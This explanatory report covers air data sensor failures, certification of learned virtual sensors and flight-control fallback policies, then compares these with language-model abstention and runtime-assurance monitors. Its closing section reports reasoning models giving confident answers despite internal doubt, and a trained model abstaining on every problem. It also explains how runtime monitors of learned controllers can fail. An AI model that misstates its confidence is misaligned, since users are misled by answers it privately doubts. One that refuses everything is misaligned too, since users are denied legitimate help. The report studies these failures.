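Engineers normally break an aircraft function down into increasingly detailed requirements, then show which lines of code implement each one. For example, a reviewer can find the code for the A330's 30-knot rule, check the threshold, and test it with drops of 29 and 31 knots in one second.

None of the 433 numbers in the Torino network corresponds to a requirement. A reviewer can confirm that the code multiplies and adds them correctly, but can't judge whether a particular weight should be 0.31 or 0.35. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, identifies this as the gap in current rules. The design comes from data, people can't readily understand it, and its details don't trace to the function's purpose.

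Testing every case isn't possible either. If engineers divided each of the 16 inputs into just ten ranges, there would be 10 million billion combinations. At a thousand tests a second, they would take more than 300,000 years. (Many of the combinations could never occur in flight, but somebody would have to work out which.)

Lerro and Battipede chose a network with frozen weights partly because they expected it to be easier to certify than a Kalman filter. The network always gives the same output for the same inputs, whereas a Kalman filter's output also depends on its earlier estimates. This makes the network's tests repeatable but doesn't guarantee that its output is correct.

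They also limit the correction the network can make in service, and engineers can verify that limit by ordinary methods. If the limit were 3 degrees, a few lines of code would guarantee that the final angle stayed within 3 degrees of the rough estimate, whatever the network's output.

For the rest, the evidence must come from the data and the training process. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, asks how developers selected and labelled their data, whether the data represent real operations, and how well the model performs on cases outside the training set. The Sandia test would be only a first step by that standard.

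### The rules in late 2026

Neither Europe nor the United States has finished its rules for machine learning on aircraft.

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. It sets out general specifications for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and these specifications could later extend to all of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its replies by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

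In June 2026, EASA also released a draft third issue of its guidance, the AI concept paper. The draft extends the guidance to cover automation with no person present and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August.

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people, from background analysis up to automation with little or no human involvement. This scale doesn't suit virtual sensors well, because a speed on a pilot's display only supports a human decision and would probably rank near the bottom, even though a wrong speed can be deadly. The usual classes of failure severity are a better guide to how much evidence such a sensor needs.

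The joint standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, will supply much of the technical detail, and EASA's proposal already refers to the draft. The committee writing the standard started in 2019, and its first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why existing standards can't be used reliably for AI.

A ballot on the new standard, ED-324, drew about 1,800 comments in early 2025, and the publication date has slipped since. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026, and the working group's page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

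The standard's first issue will apply only to supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers, and only if they stop learning before they enter service. Both the Torino and the Sandia networks meet these conditions. But the first issue goes no higher than assurance level C, so a company can't use it if the safety assessment calls for level A or B.

That rules out a function whose failure would be catastrophic on a large airliner. Certification may be easier on light aircraft, since EUROCAE notes that many of them require only level C for the same failure. MIDAS probably falls in between, because its makers designed it for commuter aircraft and developed its electronics with level B in mind.

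The FAA has no separate regulation for AI. FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from 2024, applies the existing safety requirements and looks to industry standards for the missing methods. It starts with low-risk uses and treats models with frozen weights separately from those that keep learning in flight. It holds the designer responsible for the system's behaviour, however the system acquired it. FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on machine learning, acknowledges that assuring the safety of such systems can't rely on traditional design assurance.

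The roadmap cites one precedent, ACAS X, the latest standard for collision avoidance systems. ACAS X replaced rules written for particular scenarios with weighted risk models that engineers developed through machine learning.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, still calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It also assesses run-time assurance, in which a simpler, conventionally verified system monitors the machine-learning system and takes over if the latter leaves safe limits.

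### Monitor, backup display or flight control input

A learned air data sensor could have three roles on an airliner. The failure classes below are estimates, since a manufacturer has to justify its own for each aircraft:

| Role | What a wrong estimate does | Likely failure class | Covered by the first issue of ED-324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory monitor | Gives the crew a false message, or none | Minor or major | Probably |
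| Backup display | Shows a wrong speed when the crew have little else | Hazardous or worse | Doubtful |
| Input to flight control | Moves the controls, or leaves a protection inactive | Catastrophic | No |

**Advisory monitor.** This is the easiest role, because the ordinary sensors and protections keep working even if the estimate is wrong. A model's estimate of angle of attack could prompt a message that two vanes may have frozen. A wrong message can still do harm, as the misleading fault message on the Lufthansa A321 did. The role is advisory only while people make the decision. A monitor that could reject an air data reference by itself would in effect be an input to flight control.

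**Backup display.** The crew would use a backup display only after the main speeds had failed, which reduces the risk. If they lost all reliable airspeed once in 100,000 hours, and the backup was badly wrong on one in 1,000 of those occasions, they would face a wrong backup speed once in 100 million hours. That rate is within the limit for a hazardous failure but not for a catastrophic one.

The multiplication works only if the two failures are independent. The Torino network would not meet this condition if it supplied the angle of attack for a backup speed, because it needs airspeed from the pitot probe. A network may also have trained on few or no flights through ice crystals thick enough to block several probes, because such flights are rare. A learned display would have to improve on the synthetic airspeeds that Boeing and Airbus already calculate from lift, using equations that engineers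 can check term by term.

**Input to flight control.** If the flight controls use the estimate directly, a wrong value can move the aircraft before the pilots can question it, as false angle-of-attack data did on Qantas flight 72. Even after smoothing, the largest angle error in the Sandia test was slightly more than the A330's margin to its stall warning in cruise. Smoothing also reduced the output from about 62 estimates a second to 10. A pilot reading a display wouldn't notice the lower rate, but it might affect a control law that has to react to a gust.

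A manufacturer could limit the network's influence by capping its output, or by using it only to choose between vanes that disagree. In the second case, the network would still determine which angle of attack the protections act on, so the safety case would need strong evidence that it rarely picks the wrong vane.

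## When to drop protections and when to keep them

A monitor can show that air data are probably wrong, but designers still have to decide how the flight controls should respond. If the computers drop the stall protection, a frozen vane can no longer cause them to push the nose down. But the pilots then have to fly without it, often while dealing with the failure. The right choice depends on how likely the data are to be wrong, and on how much harm would come from wrongly dropping the protection or wrongly keeping it.

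### Comparing the two costs

Let p be the chance that the data are wrong, A the expected harm if a protection runs on wrong data, and S the expected harm of flying without it. If a protection does no harm when its data are correct, keeping it costs p times A on average, and dropping it costs S. Keeping it is better when

pA < S

or, put another way, when p is below S/A.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping a protection active on wrong data would destroy 1,000 aircraft per million events, and that flying without it would destroy 200. The two choices are then equally safe when p, the probability that the data are wrong, is 0.2. If the data are as likely to be wrong as right, keeping the protection would destroy 500 aircraft per million events, more than the 200 lost without it, so the computers should drop it.

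An independent check can reverse this choice. Suppose the check agrees with 95% of good readings and 5% of bad ones. If it agrees, the chance that the data are wrong falls to

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05

| | p | Aircraft lost per million events if kept | If dropped | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.5 | 500 | 200 | drop |
| Check agrees | 0.05 | 50 | 200 | keep |
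| Check disagrees | 0.95 | 950 | 200 | drop |

Without the check, the better policy loses 200 aircraft. With it, the loss rate is 50 in half the events and 200 in the other half, which averages 125. The check is useful only when it can change the choice, which with these figures requires p to start between about 1% and 83%.

The least certain number here is the 5% of bad readings that the check is assumed to agree with. If the ice that blocks the probes also disturbs the check, the two may well agree when both are wrong. If the check agreed with half of the bad readings, agreement would lower p only to 0.34, and dropping the protection would still be better. In this example, agreement no longer justifies keeping the protection once the check agrees with more than about 24% of bad readings.

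*Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation* (2016) deals with cases in which two of the three airspeed or angle-of-attack sensors fail at once. Its method doesn't use the other air data sensors as a check, because they have probably become unreliable too.

### How well crews cope without the protection

Safety depends heavily on the pilots. Boeing has tried to work out how reliable they need to be, starting from the rule that a failure may cause a catastrophe at most once in a billion flight hours. Its engineers found that airspeed became unreliable in flight about once in 10 million hours, so meeting the rule requires that at most one crew in 100 mishandle it.

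The record cast doubt on how well crews handle unreliable airspeed. They responded well during take-off, when they routinely check their speed at 80 knots, but less well in flight.

One in 100 may also be too lenient a target. At Boeing's rate, airlines flying 100 million hours a year would have about ten events a year. Airbus reports that its digital backup speed activates more than once a day, though many of those activations are probably mild. If serious events were ten times as common as Boeing estimated, the target would have to be no more than one crew in 1,000 mishandling them.

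Boeing then reproduced many kinds of airspeed failure in simulators and looked for features of the cockpit, procedures and training that would help or hinder a crew. Most of the potential problems arose between understanding the failure and choosing the right procedure. When several airspeed channels fail, different systems can give contradictory alerts, which makes it harder for pilots to find the checklist they need.

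Boeing also took part in a study of 31 accidents and serious incidents. Eight crews, about 30% of those that noticed something wrong with the airspeed, didn't understand what it meant. Five of the eight lacked knowledge or training, including three that didn't know the limits of their autopilot. The other three fixed on a wrong explanation or didn't trust an airspeed indicator that was correct.

Stall and overspeed warnings came on together in nine of the 31 cases, and six of those aircraft left their normal flight envelope. The stall warning was genuine in five of the nine, the overspeed warning was genuine in two, and the records are inconclusive for the other two. A pilot who had to guess would therefore have been right more often believing the stall warning.

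We can't estimate S from these figures, because the study selected cases that had already gone badly. By contrast, the 13 A330 and A340 crews that BEA examined all kept their aircraft within safe limits. But the selected cases do show that S can vary widely between crews. All seven accidents among them happened when the pilots could see nothing useful outside, while the crews who responded properly at every stage kept their aircraft within the flight envelope.

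Training and displays can lower S. An instructor quoted in Flight Safety Australia teaches pilots to begin by setting a known power and pitch attitude, which requires no air data, and to work out what has failed only once the aircraft is under control. When Fabre and colleagues tested their display of pitch and thrust targets, all 22 pilots liked having the false airspeed crossed out, because this reminded them not to use it.

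The evidence on crews also shows a flaw in the simple formula, which treats A and S as separate. A protection running on wrong data may fail to act when the pilots need it, as on the XL Airways A320, so A has to include S, the harm of having no protection. In the example, A would be 200 for the missing protection plus 800 for wrong activations. If a startled crew at night raised S to 600, A would rise to 1,400 and the break-even value of p would rise from 0.2 to 0.43.

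The case for keeping a doubtful protection is therefore stronger when pilots are startled. But startled pilots would probably also respond worse if the protection pushed the nose down for no reason, which would raise A further and weaken that case.

### Why p is hard to estimate

If sensors failed independently, engineers could calculate p from each sensor's failure rate. For example, if each of three probes had a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong on a given flight, the chance that at least two were wrong would be about 3 in a million. If there were also a one-in-10,000 chance of flying through ice that blocks at least two probes together, the total would rise to about 103 in a million, nearly all of it from the ice.

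Engineers can measure a single probe's failure rate from ordinary service, but they have far less data on storms that block several probes at once. The chance of such a common fault also changes from minute to minute. It is much higher near the top of a thunderstorm than in clear air, so a fixed value of p would be too low near the storm and too high for most of the flight.

Wind also makes p harder to estimate. Wan, Keviczky and Verhaegen (2016) point out in *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* that a monitor that completely cancelled the effect of wind would also cancel the fault.

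This comparison matters even if no airliner displays a value of p. A rule that rejects an airspeed after a 30-knot drop in one second reflects a judgement about how likely such a drop is to be false and how much harm a false reading would do. Stating the harms explicitly makes that judgement easier to question.

### Different protections need different data

The computers can decide separately whether to keep each protection. Deimos Space's *Project Final Report* (2016) describes RECONFIGURE, a European project in which Airbus and nine partners looked for ways to keep more functions after failures. The report distinguishes between acting on a measurement directly, as stall protection does with angle of attack, and using it to adjust how strongly the controls respond, as normal law does with airspeed.

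A wrong value usually does more harm when a protection relies on it than when it only adjusts the control law's response. Designers normally make the control law stable despite some error in a measurement used only for adjustment. They can also replace a lost airspeed with a fixed, cautious value for this purpose, but a stall protection needs the current angle of attack, which no fixed value can replace.

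Ossmann and Joos, in *Combining sensor monitoring and fault tolerant control*, turned this into a plan for the same project:

| Sensors lost | Control law | Protection against too high an angle of attack |
|---|---|---|
| One or two of each kind | normal | kept, using the remaining good sensors |
| All three angle-of-attack sensors | normal law's handling | dropped |
| All three airspeeds, or all six sensors | backup law that doesn't use airspeed | dropped |

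The first row depends on finding the good sensor. Ossmann and Joos monitor each sensor without using the other five, so that two matching errors can't outvote a correct reading. Their monitors raised no false alarms in about 3,000 simulated runs without faults, and missed no faults in 3,000 more runs that had them. Detection took 0.87 seconds on average and 11 seconds at worst.

These are good results, but 3,000 runs are too few to show the very low error rates that airliners need. Even with no errors, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Eleven seconds is also a long time if a protection is already pushing the nose down.

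In the last row, the aircraft drops stall protection even when the vanes are working. That may be because the safe angle depends on Mach number, which the aircraft can't calculate reliably without airspeed. Using the lowest safe angle at all speeds would avoid the problem, but pilots then couldn't use all of the wing's lift when flying slowly near the ground.

### Dropping everything that depends on suspect data

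The best argument for this policy is that it can act faster than a pilot. On Qantas flight 72, the false nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, and no pilot could have diagnosed it before it injured people. Engineers can also design and test each simpler law in advance. Deimos Space calls this approach fully satisfactory and well suited to certification.

The main objection to dropping protections is that pilots lose help when they most need it, as when Air France flight 447 stalled after the handover. A fault that lasts seconds can also leave a crew without protections for hours, as it did north of Darwin. How well this policy works therefore depends on the control law that pilots are left with, which researchers at DLR have been trying to make easier to fly.

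### DLR's flight tests

Milz, May and Looye (2024), in *Flight Testing Air Data Sensor Failure Handling with Hybrid Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion*, tested a law meant to keep roughly the same handling when some or all of the air data are lost. It is based on dynamic inversion, which works backwards from the motion the pilot wants to the control deflection that would produce it. In simplified form, the equation for pitch is

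pitch acceleration = f + gδ

where δ is the elevator deflection, g is the pitch acceleration that each degree of elevator produces, and f covers everything else acting on the aircraft. The computer subtracts f from the acceleration it wants and divides by g to get the deflection.

Ordinary dynamic inversion uses a model that needs air data to calculate f, the part of the aircraft's acceleration that the elevator doesn't cause. The "sensory" version measures the aircraft's total acceleration and subtracts the elevator's contribution. DLR's hybrid uses the model for fast changes and the sensors for slow ones, but it can use the sensory version alone if the air data fail.

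Suppose the pilot's command calls for a pitch acceleration of 3 degrees per second squared, the aircraft's current pitch acceleration is 1, and each degree of elevator adds 0.5. The computer must add 4 degrees of elevator. It doesn't need to calculate how airspeed and angle of attack produced the current acceleration.

But the g that each degree adds still depends on airspeed. If the computer assumed that each degree added only 0.25 g, it would command 8 more degrees, twice as many as it should. Assuming a higher value would be safer, because the response would be weaker and the computer could correct it in later steps. Airbus takes the same precaution when it fixes alternate law's settings for high speed.

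The test aircraft was a Cessna Citation business jet with ordinary mechanical controls, which an experimental fly-by-wire system moves through the autopilot's motors (Weiser, Milz and colleagues, 2024, *Flight Testing Advanced Control Functions on a Passenger Aircraft*). The engineers could switch between the model-based, sensory and hybrid versions in flight. Their August 2023 campaign included the hybrid.

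Milz and colleagues report that the flights validated the law's intended features, though good handling doesn't replace a stall limit. The flights are stronger evidence than a simulation because the method needs accurately timed measurements of acceleration and control position, and Weiser and colleagues found such timing hard to test on the ground. But the pilots flew from cards that listed each test beforehand, so the flights can't show how much the law would help a surprised airline crew.

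Ossmann and Joos's backup law is simpler. It uses pitch rate, pitch acceleration and load factor, and its settings don't change with speed. In simulations at more than 220 points across the aircraft's operating range, it responded to small stick movements about as well as the normal law. At 214 points, its commands could have been nearly twice as strong before the aircraft became unstable. Simplicity is an advantage because a backup law has to work on the rare flights when other systems have failed.

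### Keeping limits that need only trusted data

Ice in a pitot probe is not evidence that a gyroscope is wrong. If the chance that attitude data are wrong is one in 1,000, keeping an attitude limit loses only one aircraft per million events in the example, even with A at 1,000. The limit is worth keeping if it saves more aircraft than that. This is the strongest argument for keeping limits on bank, load factor and pitch when airspeed data are unreliable. Airbus's alternate law keeps the load factor limit but drops normal law's pitch protection, although Airbus has since developed a separate pitch limit for some A320s in alternate law.

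The main objection is that these limits don't prevent a stall, because a descending aircraft can stall with its nose at a permitted angle. Pilots who know that some protections remain may expect more from them than they can provide.

Designers also have to establish that the trusted data are separate from the suspect data. Attitude data don't come from a probe, but that alone isn't a reason to trust them. The faulty unit on Qantas flight 72 supplied both air data and inertial data, and a different fault might have corrupted both without warning.

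### Letting pilots override the limits

On Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the controls resist a pilot who approaches a limit, but the pilot can push or pull through the resistance. The best argument for this design is that if a false reading activates the protection, the pilot can overcome it at once without working out which sensor has failed. The Lufthansa copilot could not do this when his aircraft lowered its nose while he was pulling back on the stick.

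*Failure Handling on a Split-Flap Ultralight General Aviation Aircraft* (Milz, May and colleagues, 2024) describes an aircraft with the override built into its control surfaces. Each surface has two parts. The pilot moves one through cables or rods, and an electric motor moves the other. The pilot's parts always have more effect, so the pilot can compensate for any mistake by the electronics. Airliners use powered controls, so their designers have to give the pilot priority in other ways.

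The main objection is that a pilot can also override a correct protection. The pilot flying on flight 447 kept pulling back during almost a minute of stall warnings, and he might well have done the same against a heavier control. The force needed to override a protection can also depend on suspect data, since the 787's column became lighter when its indicated airspeed fell. An override also has to stay in effect, whereas MCAS on the 737 MAX repeatedly commanded the nose down after pilots countered it.

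### Letting pilots force a reversion

Pilots could instead be able to turn a protection off. The aircraft would keep its firm limits in normal flight, so a startled pilot couldn't pull past them by instinct, but the crew could disable a protection that was clearly acting in error. The 2014 Airbus procedure for frozen vanes, in which the crew turn off any two air data references, works this way.

The main objection is that pilots have to recognise the fault first. The Lufthansa crew flew for about 55 minutes before they found a combination of switches that worked. A memorised procedure lets pilots respond much faster, but not fast enough for a violent movement that is over in two seconds. Turning off air data also removes more than the faulty protection.

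A switch for the protection alone would avoid those other losses. It would also be easier to misuse, because a crew who mistook a real stall warning for a false one could turn off the protection when they needed it. Forced reversion is therefore most useful against slow faults that the monitors miss. With sudden faults, the computers have to reject the data before the protection acts.

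## What learned systems that abstain or degrade can take from this

A flight control computer with doubtful air data can act on the data or fall back on a simpler mode. A language model that may be about to give a wrong answer and a self-driving car that may have missed an obstacle have a similar choice. Aviation's safeguards carry over fairly well to cars and drones, where a second measurement is often available, but less well to language models, which often have nothing comparable to check against.

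### When a model should decline to answer

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The usual rule for setting the threshold comes from C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, abstaining costs R and a right answer costs nothing. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering costs (1 − p)E on average. The model should answer when that is less than R, which means when

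p > 1 − R/E

Deciding whether a learned system should abstain takes the same kind of comparison as deciding whether to keep or drop a flight protection. If abstaining is 0.3 times as bad as an error, the system should abstain when its probability of being correct is below 0.7.

For example, suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is 95% confident on 40 of them, 80% on 30, 60% on 20 and 30% on the last 10, and these figures are accurate. An error costs 1 and an abstention 0.3:

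| Answers only above | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (answers everything) | 100% | 23 | 23% | 23 |
| 50% | 90% | 16 | 18% | 19 |
| 70% | 70% | 8 | 11% | 17 |
| 90% | 40% | 2 | 5% | 20 |

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage at every confidence threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. If the confidence figures were random, the risk would stay at about 23% however few questions the model answered.

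Ordinary training can work against abstention, because if only a correct answer earns a reward, a wild guess is never worse than admitting ignorance. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, so an attempt has a higher expected reward than the fallback only when its chance of success exceeds c. But when they trained a small model this way on mathematics problems with c at 0.4, it ended up abstaining on every problem. A model that almost always abstains has hardly any successes to learn from.

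They then trained models to maximise a different quantity:

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

The first term falls steeply as successes become rare, which pushes the model to keep trying. On AIME, a US school mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems, while successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

That is a very good trade, but the model still answered too often. If it attempted every problem at the least cautious setting, it solved about 21% of them there and 18% at the most cautious setting. About a third of its answers at the most cautious setting were therefore wrong, when Chow's rule would allow at most a fifth. The new objective may be partly responsible, because it only approximates the rule. With c at 0.8, a model that maximised the objective would still have a 40% chance of attempting a problem it had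 an even chance of solving.

### Handing control to a simpler system

A moving car can't abstain by doing nothing. In runtime assurance, a monitor handles this by switching control from a complex learned controller to a simpler one that engineers have verified. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. The simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It doesn't have to do the same job as the complex one, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

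The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still recover. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 33 metres to stop. If its sensors update every half second, it may travel another 10 metres before the monitor receives a new reading. The monitor therefore has to hand over control at least 43 metres from the obstacle.

When an automated driving system can't continue and no driver takes over, its last resort is a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The car stops in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder or, failing that, its own lane. An airliner can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep it flying. Being able to stop makes the car's fallback much simpler to design, though a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger.

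Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe flight tests of runtime assurance on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The software repeatedly predicted what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, and how close that would bring it to its limits. It then blended two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is close to 0 far from a limit and reaches 1 at the limit. The pilots deliberately tried to fly through altitude limits and a virtual boundary, and the system stopped them in all 14 tests, apart from brief overshoots of the load factor limit by fractions of a g.

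This is strong evidence that such a monitor can work on a real aircraft. But the monitor supervised a human pilot, and the tests didn't include faulty sensors. It also enforced only the limits it was given. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

### An independent source of evidence

The 787 can compare its measured airspeed with one it calculates from lift. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a set of documents it searches before answering. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly abstained on 3.7% of unanswerable questions without a search and 71.3% with one. With a search, it still attempted 95.1% of the answerable questions, down from 97.6% without one.

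With repeated searches, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of correct abstention fell to 66.7%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini fell from 70.3% to 52.7%. Perhaps the extra documents made some unanswerable questions look answerable. The model that answers also interprets the documents, so searching is a less independent check than a separate airspeed calculation.

Self-driving cars have a closer equivalent in their cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) added sensor faults to Baidu's Apollo driving system in simulation. In each run of 100 scenarios, a slightly misaligned camera caused 0.6 safety violations on average, while a misaligned LiDAR caused 95. The LiDAR could compensate for a faulty camera, but the reverse was hardly ever true, so having two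 sensors gave much less protection than it seemed to.

Strong light can disrupt both sensors at once, much as ice crystals can block several pitot probes. When Tian and colleagues repeated some of the simulated failures with a real vehicle, they reproduced 92% of the strong-light failures on average, compared with 60% of those from a partly covered camera lens. The researchers searched for harmful versions of each fault and counted blocked traffic and unfinished journeys as violations, along with collisions, so these figures aren't failure rates for ordinary driving.

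### Several levels of degradation

Airbus's newer autopilots lose functions in steps as air data sources fail. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on a simulated car whose learned controller had missed a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it in all ten runs with the learned controller alone, but always stopped in time with a verified safety layer.

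When the obstacle was in the next lane, a car whose safety layer could only make an emergency stop finished its route in one run out of ten. Adding the intermediate step of easing off the throttle raised that to seven, and neither version caused a collision. In a separate simulator, the safety layer passed information about the obstacle to the route planner so it could replan before the safety layer intervened. The car finished 29 of 39 runs, even with the obstacle in its own lane.

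Another option is to change the controller's inputs and leave it in charge. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two safeguards for a learned system that keeps small drones apart when satellite navigation is poor. Restricting the system's actions produced no measurable gain in safety. Giving it worst-case positions instead cut near collisions by 90%, because it could still use the avoidance manoeuvres it had learned. Airbus's alternate law similarly uses a cautious fixed airspeed.

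A language model can also degrade in steps, by answering part of a question, asking for a missing detail or passing the task to another model. There is less evidence on how well models do this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, but counted both "I don't know" and a suitable partial answer as abstention.

### A clear announcement of what was lost

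On Air France flight 447, the computers partly diagnosed the iced probes but didn't display the diagnosis. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in the two pairs of models they compared. The models often gave a definite answer even when their reasoning contained expressions of doubt.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain.

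These models are now old, and the problem looks at least partly fixable. The models in AbstentionBench did better when given an instruction describing when to abstain. Arora and colleagues' models learned to express doubt in their reasoning and then answer "I don't know".

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that combining several sensors in a driving system can mask a degraded one without identifying it. The car may drive normally, but its safety margin has shrunk, and neither the driver nor the maintenance staff knows which sensor to distrust. A useful announcement would name the degraded sensor and the functions that depend on it.

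### Returning when the fault clears

The A350 restores normal law about ten seconds after a speed source recovers. Simplex systems can also return control to the high-performance controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor does this once the system is safe and stable.

If software returns control too readily, control can switch rapidly between it and the pilot. This happened when the F-16's pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the aircraft bobbed up and down. Giving the software more authority near the limit would have reduced the switching, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control. A waiting period like the A350's can also help, but it keeps the system in the fallback longer.

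Driving research covers recovery less thoroughly. Bansal and colleagues ended each run when an emergency stop brought the car to a halt, so they didn't test whether it could safely set off again. Possenti and colleagues have released software that adds 94 kinds of sensor fault to recorded data in bursts and labels each faulty frame. Researchers could use it to measure how soon a system relies on a sensor again after a fault ends, and how often it does so too early.

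For a language model, the equivalent of a fault clearing is usually new information. If a user asks for a drug dose without giving the patient's weight, the model should abstain, then answer once it has the weight. Evaluators can't check whether the model goes on to answer if they ask each question only once.

### A fallback that does not use the suspect input

Designers can most easily go wrong by letting the fallback depend on the input that failed. Alternate law can work without airspeed, but a learned system's fallback may share an input with the controller it replaces.

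Bansal and colleagues model what happens when a safety layer shares a processing stage with the learned obstacle detector it guards. Suppose the stage and the detector are both faulty. In their model, the probability that the fault leads to unsafe driving is zero if the safety layer is separate. If the safety layer also uses the shared stage, the probability is f₁f₃, where f₁ is the probability that the detector's fault affects the driving and f₃ is the probability that the shared fault spreads to the safety layer. With values of 0.8 and 0.5, this is 40%. They therefore forbid the safety layer from using anything that feeds the detector it guards.

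The safety layer can use the learned system's estimate of the lane markings, because obstacle detection doesn't depend on it. But both functions use the same cameras and LiDAR, and the safety layer uses the LiDAR too. The proof assumes that every sensor works, so it doesn't cover sensor failures, which cause most trouble in aviation.

The F-16's monitor could have a similar weakness. Its model of the backup turn uses true airspeed, and the radius of a turn grows with the square of speed. If a blocked probe made 461 knots read as 182, as in BEA's example, the predicted radius would be less than a sixth of the real one, and the monitor would start the turn much too late. Inertial speed doesn't depend on the pitot probe, but using it would introduce errors from wind.

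### Where the comparison breaks down

**Copies of one model share errors.** Language models have the same problem as duplicated virtual sensors. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time, at least two are wrong on only 2.8% of questions when their errors are independent, but this could be close to 10% when they are copies. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for critical engineering work, notes that shared software faults are also the main concern about common-cause failure in digital controls for nuclear plants. Nuclear plants usually guard against this by using different designs. Models from different companies may still share errors if they learned from much of the same text.

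**Many tasks have no physical law to check against.** An aircraft's weight, load factor and angle of attack limit what its airspeed can be. A computer can similarly check a formal proof or run tests on a program, but a historical claim or a piece of medical advice has no comparable check. A supplied text can sometimes serve as one, but only if the text is right. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tests models on questions they must answer from a given passage. The leading models answered only 8.5% to 11.3% of the questions that the passage couldn't settle, compared with 29% to 51% for open-weight models without extra training.

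**Confidence can be miscalibrated.** In the example of 100 questions, suppose the model was right on only 60% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence. With the threshold at 70%, the total penalty would rise from 17 to 23, and answering only the 40 questions in the most confident group would give a lower total. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs may catch some of these cases, but a model can also be overconfident on familiar questions.

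A model's abstention rate is a poor guide to how well it detects its errors. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. The model that abstained most also had one of the two largest increases, so its abstentions weren't entirely indiscriminate.

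**The person taking over may be unprepared.** The pilots of flight 447 were professionally trained and had each other's help, but the aircraft still stalled about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A driver taking over from an automated system may have been looking at something else, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in the ten seconds the driver might need to understand the situation. A user of a language model usually has more time, but may not know enough about the subject to finish the task or find the mistake.

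The fallback should therefore keep things safe without help, as a minimal-risk manoeuvre does. A software agent can do the equivalent by stopping before a step it can't reverse. Arora and colleagues tested this in the puzzle game Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game. When a model earned half the full reward for avoiding mines without finishing, its losses fell from 17% of games to 6%, and its wins rose from 67% to 77%. They haven't tried the method on coding agents or long tasks, where it is often much harder to define a safe place to stop.
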